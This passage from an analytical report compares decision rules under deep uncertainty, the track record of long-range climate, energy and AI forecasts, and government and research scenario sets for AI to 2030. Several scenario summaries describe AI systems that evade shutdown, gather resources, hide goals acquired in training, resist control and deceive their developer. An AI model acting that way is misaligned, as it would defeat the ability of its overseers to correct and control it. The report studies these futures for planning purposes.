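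Imprecise probabilities can represent this position. Morgan observes that a person's confidence in a probability depends on how solid the evidence is, and that members of a group may read the same evidence differently. A single figure of 5 per cent loses that information. Some decision theorists therefore describe beliefs with a set of probabilities, in this case everything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. They disagree about how to make decisions using such a set.

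One rule is to prefer an option only if it is better for every probability in the set. Neither of the port's options meets that test, so the council could choose either. Another rule, proposed by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1989, is to compare the options by their worst expected cost. That is $10 billion for doing nothing and $2 billion for prevention, so under this rule the city should prevent the disaster. Only the most pessimistic estimate for each option affects the result. If a third group joined the panel and said 50 per cent, the council should be willing to pay up to $50 billion. Helgeson lists further proposals that attach weights to the probabilities in the set, which reduces this problem but requires the council to agree on the weights.

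Robust satisficing, the rule behind much of robust decision making, means choosing an option that is good enough across a wide range of futures. Suppose the council can tolerate any loss below $5 billion. Prevention costs $2 billion with or without the disaster, so it is acceptable in both futures, while doing nothing is acceptable only if the disaster doesn't come. Under this rule, the council would choose prevention without needing to estimate the probability of the disaster.

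In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether this rule relies on the probabilities it is meant to do without. In the port example, the rule would recommend prevention even if everyone agreed that the chance was one in a billion, because it counts the two futures equally. One can avoid this by asking whether the expected cost is acceptable under each group's estimate. Doing nothing would then be acceptable at one in a billion, and in the original dispute it would be unacceptable only under the second group's estimate. This version seems better, but it requires probabilities again.

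Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the best option and still care about robustness. If prevention cost $6 billion, it would exceed the council's limit in both futures, and the first version of the rule would recommend doing nothing, even if all the experts agreed on 10 per cent, when prevention would save $4 billion on average. They defend the rule by drawing on voting theory. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes and the one with the most approvals wins. Choosing the plan that is acceptable in the most futures works the same way. People only have to judge what is acceptable in each future, which they may be able to do even when they can't put a precise value on every outcome. The argument is most persuasive where the limit marks a real threshold, such as the loss that would bankrupt the city,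 and much weaker where somebody chose the limit because it was a round number.

### Asking only for the probability that matters

The two sides are closer in practice than the dispute of 2001 suggests. Nakicenovic also co-wrote *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), which opposes consensus probabilities for climate policy but does not reject probability itself. The essay distinguishes using probability to make a claim about the world, such as "High climate sensitivity is less likely than low", from using it to summarize what a model implies, such as "Policy A is better than policy B if sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below". People who disagree about sensitivity can still agree on the second statement. Lempert and colleagues recommend finding a robust policy first and only then asking how likely its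 remaining dangers would have to be for another policy to be better.

Morgan wants probabilities in projections but recommends much the same procedure for the long term. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan advises analysts to start with the decision and ask whether a different prediction would change it. If it wouldn't, they don't need the prediction. If it would, but nobody can predict precisely enough, they should look for robust choices or choices they can make in stages.

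Helgeson uses a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs to illustrate how this reduces experts' work. The study first calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would cause the existing system to meet demand in fewer than 95 per cent of years. This divided future climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then had to judge only the chance of "too dry", which is much easier than estimating the full distribution of Boston's future weather. But "too dry" includes both a slight shortfall and a disaster, so its probability is a poor guide to how bad a failure would be.

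Preventing the port's catastrophe costs as much as it saves on average if the chance of the disaster is 2 per cent. The experts' estimates lie on both sides of that figure, so the council still has to decide whom to believe, but it only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 2 per cent. Prevention would be worth buying on either group's estimate if it cost less than $100 million, and on neither if it cost more than $10 billion. Between those prices, the decision depends on the experts' hundredfold disagreement, which the method cannot settle.

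## How accurate have long-range projections been?

When two groups of experts disagree by a factor of a hundred, the council could check how earlier projections turned out before deciding whom to believe. It would first have to decide what counts as a wrong projection. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* reports that after climate researchers dropped RCP8.5's level of emissions in 2026, the US president posted that a United Nations committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But RCP8.5 was a scenario, not a forecast, so the world taking a different path doesn't make it wrong.

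### What can be scored

One outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong, because events with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)². Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. Hardly anyone has made enough eighty-year forecasts to be scored this way.

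A set of scenarios can fail in other ways. The actual path may fall outside its range, the set may omit a driver that turns out to matter, or it may lead people to poor decisions. Judging a set only by whether its range contained the outcome favours wide ranges. A range of zero to ten metres would almost certainly contain the sea-level rise at the port, but nobody could use it to design a barrier.

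A projection can miss because the assumptions were wrong or because the model was. An analyst can separate these errors by running the old model again with what actually happened to the drivers:

observed − projected = (observed − rerun) + (rerun − projected).

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the error in the assumptions. Suppose that forty years ago the port's analysts assumed an exposure of 2, a hazard of 1.5 and an unprotected share of 0.8, and projected a yearly loss of 2.4. Exposure actually rose to 3, hazard reached only 1.25, and the unprotected share stayed at 0.8. Rerunning the model with the actual values gives 3.0. If the city now loses 3.6 a year, each error accounts for half of the miss. If it loses 2.4, the projection matches the loss only because two errors of 0.6 cancelled out.

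### Climate models and the emissions put into them

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, made this separation for 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was earlier. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four were too warm and three were too cool.

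The forcing that the modellers had assumed was clearly too strong or too weak in about half of the projections. To correct for this, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing in each model with the same ratio in the real world:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing.

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Some of that improvement may come from the test itself, because uncertainty in estimates of past forcing widens the margin within which a projection passes.

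Each projection also received a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than assuming no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction, because increases for some projections offset decreases for others.

| Projection | Skill, temperature | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
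| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The two models from 1970 got the temperature right partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. They left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. They also assumed that the atmosphere responds at once, ignoring the delay as the deep ocean absorbs heat, which made the warming per unit of forcing too high.

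James Hansen's Scenario B, which he presented to the US Congress in 1988 and called perhaps the most plausible of his three, projected warming about 54 per cent faster than what was observed. Its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the best estimate of what happened, mainly because it overestimated methane and halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that the model also warmed roughly a fifth too much per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. Some of the error in the assumptions arose because the 1987 Montreal Protocol succeeded in cutting emissions of halocarbons that damage the ozone layer.

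One member of Hausfather's team works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, but the team published its data and code, so others can check its work. Climate models have the strongest long-range record in any of the fields discussed here. But that record covers only the global average temperature, and a port needs projections for its own coast.

### Emissions: a good total from poor parts

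Climate modellers get their forcing from emissions scenarios. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compares four generations of these scenarios, from the IPCC's first set in 1990 to the SSPs, with actual emissions since 1990. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2018. That is near the middle of the three later sets, although after 2000 emissions rose above the range of the 1990 set.

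Growth was slow for most of the 1990s, fast from 1999 to 2012, and slow again afterwards. Critics called the scenarios too low when growth was fast and too high when it was slow. Pedersen and colleagues think both sets of critics read too much into a few years.

The scenarios of 1992 and 2000 would have served fairly well for planning for the world as a whole, but their details were less accurate. They underestimated emissions growth outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and generally overestimated it inside. The 1992 scenarios projected that non-fossil energy would grow by 2.8 to 4.9 per cent a year, but it grew by 1.7 per cent, partly because nuclear power did worse than most of them assumed. Someone using these scenarios to plan power stations in Asia or Europe would have done badly.

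Burgess et al. (2021) reach a less favourable conclusion in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*. They compared more recent baselines with what happened from 2005 to 2017, and attribute much of the gap in emissions to income per person growing more slowly than projected. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Pedersen and colleagues also found economic growth below the SSP range over those years, and emissions since 2010 near the bottom of it. Climate policies could explain why emissions were below a no-policy baseline, but they are a poor explanation for slow economic growth.

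Neither comparison is much of a test of the SSP modellers' foresight. They finalised the pathways in 2015–17 using historical data up to 2015 (Carbon Brief, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*), so most of the test period was already in the past. Two members of Pedersen's team had also helped produce some of the scenarios they were judging.

### Energy demand and the price of solar power

In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Craig, Gadgil and Koomey examined forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 of US energy use in 2000. Most were too high, and the forecasters were too confident in them. They had not foreseen how much more efficiently the US economy could use energy in response to the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Economists had criticised World3 for leaving out this kind of response, but many professional energy forecasters underestimated it too.

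Projections for solar power erred in the other direction, underestimating how fast costs would fall. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections from integrated assessment models of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the actual decline was 15 per cent a year. Over ten years, the actual rate reduced costs by four fifths, compared with about a quarter under the average projection.

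Having thousands of projections didn't help, because the models were all pessimistic in the same way. Many included a minimum cost for solar panels or a limit on how quickly people could install them. Way and colleagues recommend extrapolating from each technology's own history and attaching probabilities, a method that researchers had tested on past data for more than 50 technologies. This is better than relying on a modeller's guess at a minimum cost, but it requires a long price history.

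### Fifty years of *The Limits to Growth*

Critics of the World3 model in the 1970s did not yet have the data to check its projections. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared four of the model's scenarios with data on population, food, industrial output, pollution and other variables. Two scenarios fitted the data best. In one, resources are more plentiful than the original standard run assumed, and pollution eventually causes a collapse. In the other, rapid technical progress leads to a decline without a collapse. The scenario in which society deliberately limits its growth fitted worst.

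Half a century of data shows that the model's account of the growth phase was reasonable, but the dispute was always about what would follow that phase. The data could not show whether a collapse is coming, because the four scenarios differ much more after 2020 than before.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists and generalists estimate political risks over 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues reported the outcomes in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no short-run advantage.

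So experts can know something useful about politics 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. But Tetlock's team chose subjects that seldom change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. The results therefore probably overstate the accuracy of long-range political forecasting in general.

### The short record for AI

Projections of AI have a much shorter history. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. It also reports that, in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in a single year. Rewording the question can change the answer by as much.

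In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the economy, based on the computing power needed to train it. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, later reviewed her assumptions, and a reader quotes his review in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas Alexander puts the actual gain at 200 per cent. Over five years, training would become 3.7 times as efficient at her rate and 243 times as efficient at his. Her figure came mainly from a study of an easier task, on which progress was slower.

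The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found that experts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. In 2022 it asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave an average of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months, members of the institute's current panel raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040.

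Forecasts made one year ahead did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people, most recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, with the outcomes at the end of 2025.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
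| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

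Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's model o3 raised the starting values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to 72 and 24 per cent, which helped the forecasters. Their forecasts were close on three of the five benchmarks but too low on Cybench and, by a smaller margin, OSWorld. They were less accurate outside the benchmarks, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern by a factor of about three.

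Other one-year records are less impressive. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses by its own grading of 69 forecasts since 2018. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored their own January predictions and thought by early March that one, about the length of software tasks AI could complete, was clearly too cautious.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

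AI 2027, a story that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, can be partly scored because it gives dates and numbers. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and develops into superintelligence, far beyond human ability, over the rest of the year. Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster because of a 2021 post in which he described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that post and says its errors were mostly in timing, apart from a predicted wave of AI propaganda that never came. But that verdict is from a co-author of AI 2027. People also remember the post because it did well, and nobody has collected the other predictions made in 2021 for comparison.

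AI 2027 was closer to a forecast for some of its authors than for others. Eli Lifland told the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the story, so he expected slower progress than the story describes.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares how fast each quantity moved in 2025 with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. It estimates that progress overall was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, compared with a prediction of 85 per cent. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

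The 65 per cent comes from averaging over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The result for a single prediction depends just as much on what it is compared with. The length of programming task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

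By August 2026 the same group put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, with 75 as its working figure, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the group had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. The largest numerical error was again about public attention, which the story expected to rise but which hadn't changed in the survey used to measure it. The group also thinks the story was wrong about China, whose government has not merged the country's AI projects as described.

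### Which drivers do people project well?

Across these fields, projections have been most accurate where a stable physical relationship connects the driver to the outcome, as with forcing and temperature. They have also been reasonably accurate for large totals that change slowly or whose parts offset one another, such as world emissions. Spending on AI computing changed quickly and had no such physical basis, but it followed a trend that companies had a strong commercial reason to continue.

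Projections have been much less accurate for drivers that depend on how people respond to events, including energy saving after a price shock, support for nuclear power and public worry about AI. They have also been poor at predicting how fast a young technology improves. Modellers underestimated how quickly solar costs would fall and algorithms would improve, but were too optimistic about nuclear power. Because the errors run in both directions, an analyst has to use a wider range for such drivers rather than always add a margin on one side. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input she was least certain of, which suggests that modellers may know which inputs are weak even when they don't know which way they will err.

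These cases are not a fair sample of all projections, because researchers tend to revisit famous successes and failures. Nobody knows how accurate the many forgotten studies were.

### What can three years show about decades?

A short record may not show which of two rival projections is right, because they can nearly agree in the early years. Suppose one analyst thinks an AI capability will double every year indefinitely, and another thinks it will grow at nearly the same rate at first but level off at 100 times its present value. After three years, the first projection gives 8 times the present value and the second, following a standard S-shaped curve, gives 7.5 times. Data from those years could easily fit both, but after ten years the projections give 1,024 and 91 times the present value.

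AI 2027 has the same problem. Its most disputed claim is that AI will greatly speed up AI research. Most of that speed-up is set in 2027, but the pace of 65 or 75 per cent comes mainly from the years before. One of the group's estimates stretches the remaining dates by the same factor, which assumes that the later part of the story is right apart from its speed. In February the group doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on 2025, so the results gave little reason to trust either camp about the 2030s.

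A short track record is better at exposing forecasts that predicted events too late than those that predicted them too early. AI's gold-medal performance in 2025 immediately counted against forecasts that had placed it in the 2030s, but a forecast that something will happen by 2035 can't be proven wrong until then.

Even a long record is weak evidence of how likely a rare catastrophe is. Suppose the port council gives equal weight to experts who put the chance of disaster this century at 0.1 per cent and experts who put it at 10 per cent, and assumes that the risk is the same every year. Three years without a disaster should lower the weight it gives the second group from 50 to 49.9 per cent. A century without one would lower it only to 47 per cent.

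## What scenarios have been built for advanced AI?

A few years of data aren't enough to show how AI will develop, so some governments and research groups plan with scenarios. The most systematic set comes from the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and officials. The office prepared *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) quickly in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. It followed this with a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026.

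### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

In 2023 the office chose five drivers that it judged important and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how far countries cooperate. It gave each driver two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. The analysts then used general morphological analysis to remove inconsistent combinations. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part in the project.

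A scenario's place in the final five is no evidence that it will happen, because the experts were not voting on which futures were most likely. The finished scenarios also moved away from the extremes, with nearly half of their scores at 2, 3 or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

All five scenarios are deliberately unpleasant. Most of the experts thought governments would have to act to secure AI's benefits and limit its risks, so the office left out any future that was largely benign without such action. The IPCC's older storylines had the opposite bias.

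### The five futures of 2026

For the update, the office separated job losses from adoption, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. This gave it six drivers. It scored each from 1 to 5 relative to the present and to what seemed plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026. It also grouped the scenarios by whether progress slows, continues or takes off.

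| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code but still needs people for open-ended work. Most organisations give it little autonomy, and job losses are mainly in junior roles.

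In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but the slowdown comes from a conflict that disrupts the chip supply. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with the best closed ones. This makes AI cheap and reduces dependence on the United States, but it helps attackers more than defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

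In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. Dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards. People still supervise most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market and firms use AI mainly to replace staff. Only half of the people it replaces find new work, and the resulting drop in spending cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought.

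The Take-Off scenario begins when AI automates AI research. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The best of them acquired hidden goals during training and resists human control, but conceals this well. Officials dismiss the warning signs because the United States and China are in an arms race, and the system now runs critical infrastructure.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy assume equally capable AI, but Britain has stable employment in the first and recession-level unemployment in the second. The other five drivers all differ between these two scenarios, so comparing them cannot show which of the five protects jobs. The same is true of Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

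Take-Off has a similar problem. It is the only scenario in which AI surpasses experts, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so nobody can tell from the set whether the danger comes from the AI's ability, poor safeguards or the arms race. One scenario in the 2023 set, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The office merged it into Take-Off and lowered the safety score to 1, saying this reflected its themes more accurately. That may be right, but it leaves officials without a scenario for testing policies against AI that is both extremely capable and under control.

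### No likelihoods and no British policy

The Government Office for Science considers it outside the scope of its work to judge how likely its scenarios are. It says the real future will contain elements of all of them. This approach avoids a false central estimate, but it also means that almost no outcome could be evidence against the scenarios.

People who use the scenarios still have to choose which ones to consider. The Department of Health and Social Care used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and assumed high capability, because it saw the health service's main question as how to use advanced AI, not whether it will exist. This excluded every future in which progress slows, and a hospital plan that depends on rapid progress would fail in those futures.

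The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI. The Government Office for Science admitted in the earlier document that this is implausible. The assumption serves the same purpose as leaving climate policy out of the SSP baselines. In XLRM terms, British policy is a lever, while American and Chinese policies are external uncertainties and are still included in the scenarios.

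This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. The safety standards in Augmented Growth come from allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance Britain belongs to, so Britain presumably helped write them. No equivalent of an integrated assessment model exists to calculate a policy's effect either, so officials have to judge in a workshop how much a new law would change each future, and two workshops could produce different answers.

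### The OECD's four speeds

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) focus on one driver, the speed of progress. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists and wrote four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario has a historical parallel. The speed of airliners stalled after 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed, computer chips kept improving at a steady rate, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster.

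The paper scores AI on nine abilities, where 5 is human level. In late 2024, AI scored 2 or 3 on all of them. If progress stalls, those scores are unchanged in 2030. If it accelerates, seven abilities reach 5 and the two physical ones reach 4.

It also extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. For software tasks, this length starts at 137 minutes and has been doubling every seven months. If progress stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each doubling comes 10 per cent faster than the last.

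| Task, mid-2030 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Using websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The days appear to be 24 hours long, because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Twenty-four such days are 576 hours, or more than three months for someone who works 40 hours a week. Yet the accompanying text describes the tasks as taking a person roughly a month, so a reader could easily underestimate how much work the extrapolation implies.

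Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary, and nobody has measured it. The accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 per cent faster, and in 2034 if each came 3 per cent faster.

The four scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their present relative rates. Eight variants relax this assumption. In one, "Forgetful AI", systems become creative and good at checking their own reasoning but still can't retain what they learn on the job. With little extra work, the variants explore combinations of abilities that a single scale from slow to fast would miss.

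Like the British office, the OECD team assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. But the performance its experts expected for 2030 matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, although they all considered a wide range plausible.

### Has the slowest future already been ruled out?

The OECD's stalled scenario has AI completing four-hour software tasks in 2030. According to the Government Office for Science, the testing organisation METR had already measured 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published its paper, which used evidence up to October 2025. Even the paper's scenario of continued progress would not reach 12 hours until about the start of 2027, since the increase from 137 minutes takes 2.4 doublings.

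Later results point the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. According to the OECD paper, the best score in 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, was 20 per cent. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of the benchmark's hardest problems, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

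A general stall soon after 2025 is therefore no longer plausible, though a narrower one might be. AI is easier to train on software and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. One of the OECD's variants, "AI as a Narrow Tool", allows progress in such fields while all others stall. These results are also weak evidence about robots, or about work where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones. Progress could still stop at a higher level than the one the OECD chose.

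Nothing that happened by late 2026 could contradict Slow Burn, because its slowdown starts only after 2028. Its 2023 predecessor, AI Disappoints, was more pessimistic about the technology. The office changed the scenario because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer. In three years, British officials have greatly raised the lowest level of AI progress they plan for.

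### Surveys, narratives and a story with two endings

Before either set of government scenarios appeared, Kilian and colleagues combined morphological analysis with a survey in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2022). They asked specialists to rate possible features of an AI future by likelihood and impact. The respondents were more confident in a world of many interacting AI systems than in one dominated by a single powerful agent. The ratings are now mainly of historical interest because the study came out just before ChatGPT, but it includes the likelihood judgements that later scenario writers declined to give.

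In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of five scenarios written as dated narratives. One opens in mid-2025 with models that are good at code and mathematics but still get basic physics wrong. The Centre used the SSPs as a model. It also followed RAND in tying new capabilities to specific military and political crises, and Shell in considering supply bottlenecks, which for AI means chips and electricity. The Centre stresses that the link between more computing and better AI is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature, and that progress could level off if computing power, data, algorithms or money ran short.

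AI 2027, whose authors later graded its early predictions, describes a single path in far more detail. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as AI takes over its research. Late in 2027, the company finds evidence that its newest system is deceiving it, and a small committee must decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company continues because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it returns to systems that people can monitor and regains control, though a few people end up with enormous power.

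The two endings share the same history up to the committee's decision, much like two model runs with the same storms. They therefore differ only in what the authors believe that decision would change. This allows a cleaner comparison than any two of the British scenarios do. But no model was used to calculate the difference, and the story's long chain of dated events can lead readers into the conjunction fallacy.

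Take-Off has much the same plot as AI 2027, with hidden goals, a leaked memo and a race with China. But it is one of five scenarios in the British set, so an official who finds it far-fetched still has four others to plan for, while someone who rejects the main path of AI 2027 has little left to use.

### Which drivers recur, and which are missing?

| Driver | UK, 2026 | OECD | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
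| Speed of AI progress | Varies | Varies | One fast path |
| Computing power, energy and data | Part of capability | Help to set the speed | Part of the story |
| Who controls AI and can use it | Varies | Background | One company leads |
| Whether AI stays under control | Varies | Left out | Differs between endings |
| Adoption | Varies | Background | Part of the story |
| Job losses | Varies | Left out | Part of the story |
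| International rivalry | Varies | Background | Part of the story |
| Home government's response | Left out | Background | Part of the story |
| Response of voters, courts and unions | Background | Background | Background |

Speed of progress is the only driver central to all three sets. The British set is the broadest, but it describes only five of the 15,625 combinations that its six five-point scales allow. Its writers generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. They acknowledge that laws, habits or high prices could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable, but none of the five scenarios shows this.

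The last row of the table matters most for dangers that build up gradually. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, crowds protest, and AI becomes the decisive political issue. Yet firms keep automating, and people overrule AI less and less until they have lost much of their influence over decisions. The scenario leaves out the social mechanisms that would cause or prevent this gradual loss of control. It doesn't explain why voters don't elect a government that stops it, or why unions, courts and insurers go along with it.

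The authors could answer that they left out British policy on purpose, so that officials could supply it. They also acknowledge that their drivers do not focus on effects on society, and that public trust might be one of the strongest influences on adoption. Some mechanisms do appear in the scenarios. In Slow Burn, public opposition and legal liability hold AI back, and in Augmented Growth, workers who rely on AI lose the skills to manage without it.

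These are fair replies, but the rule about policy covers only the UK government, so it doesn't justify leaving out how trade unions, insurers or foreign electorates would react. Their reactions could stop a gradual loss of control early, or make it harder to reverse if enough people came to depend on AI for their income. A department that tests a policy against Transformation Economy has to guess which of these would happen.

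### Why do most sets stop at 2030?

The British and OECD scenario sets both end in 2030. So does the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025), which builds four scenarios from two axes, AI progress and the development of workers' skills.

One reason is that the evidence runs out. Hobbs and colleagues cite estimates that developers can keep increasing the computing power used for training at the current rate until about 2030, when electricity may become a limit. By then a single training run might need 6 gigawatts, more than a quarter of what all American data centres use today. They also think task length stops being a useful measure beyond about a month, so they do not extrapolate past that point. The experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions even for 2030.

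Each of the British scenarios includes a short outlook to 2040, with a warning that outcomes become much more uncertain beyond 2030. These outlooks describe risks that scenarios ending in 2030 would miss. Slow Burn looks like the safest of the five in 2030, but a later breakthrough could come when institutions are unprepared, or after China has taken the lead. In Augmented Growth, the laws and customs that kept people in charge may weaken during the 2030s.

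A short horizon can also make a difference in timing look like a difference in kind. In the OECD paper, AI matches people at most cognitive tasks by 2030 if progress accelerates, but falls well short if progress continues without accelerating. Hobbs and colleagues calculate that steady doubling could bring the same abilities by 2037, provided that energy and other limits don't intervene. The two scenarios would then be only seven years apart, a small gap for a plan that has to last until the end of the century.

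## How have scenarios been turned into estimates of AI risk?

The British and OECD scenarios describe how AI might develop by 2030, but they do not estimate how much harm each future would bring. Researchers have tried to produce such estimates in several ways. Some ask experts how likely a catastrophe would be under a stated scenario. Others trace the steps by which an AI system could lead to a particular harm and estimate each one, and still others simulate how fast AI will improve.

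### Asking 272 experts

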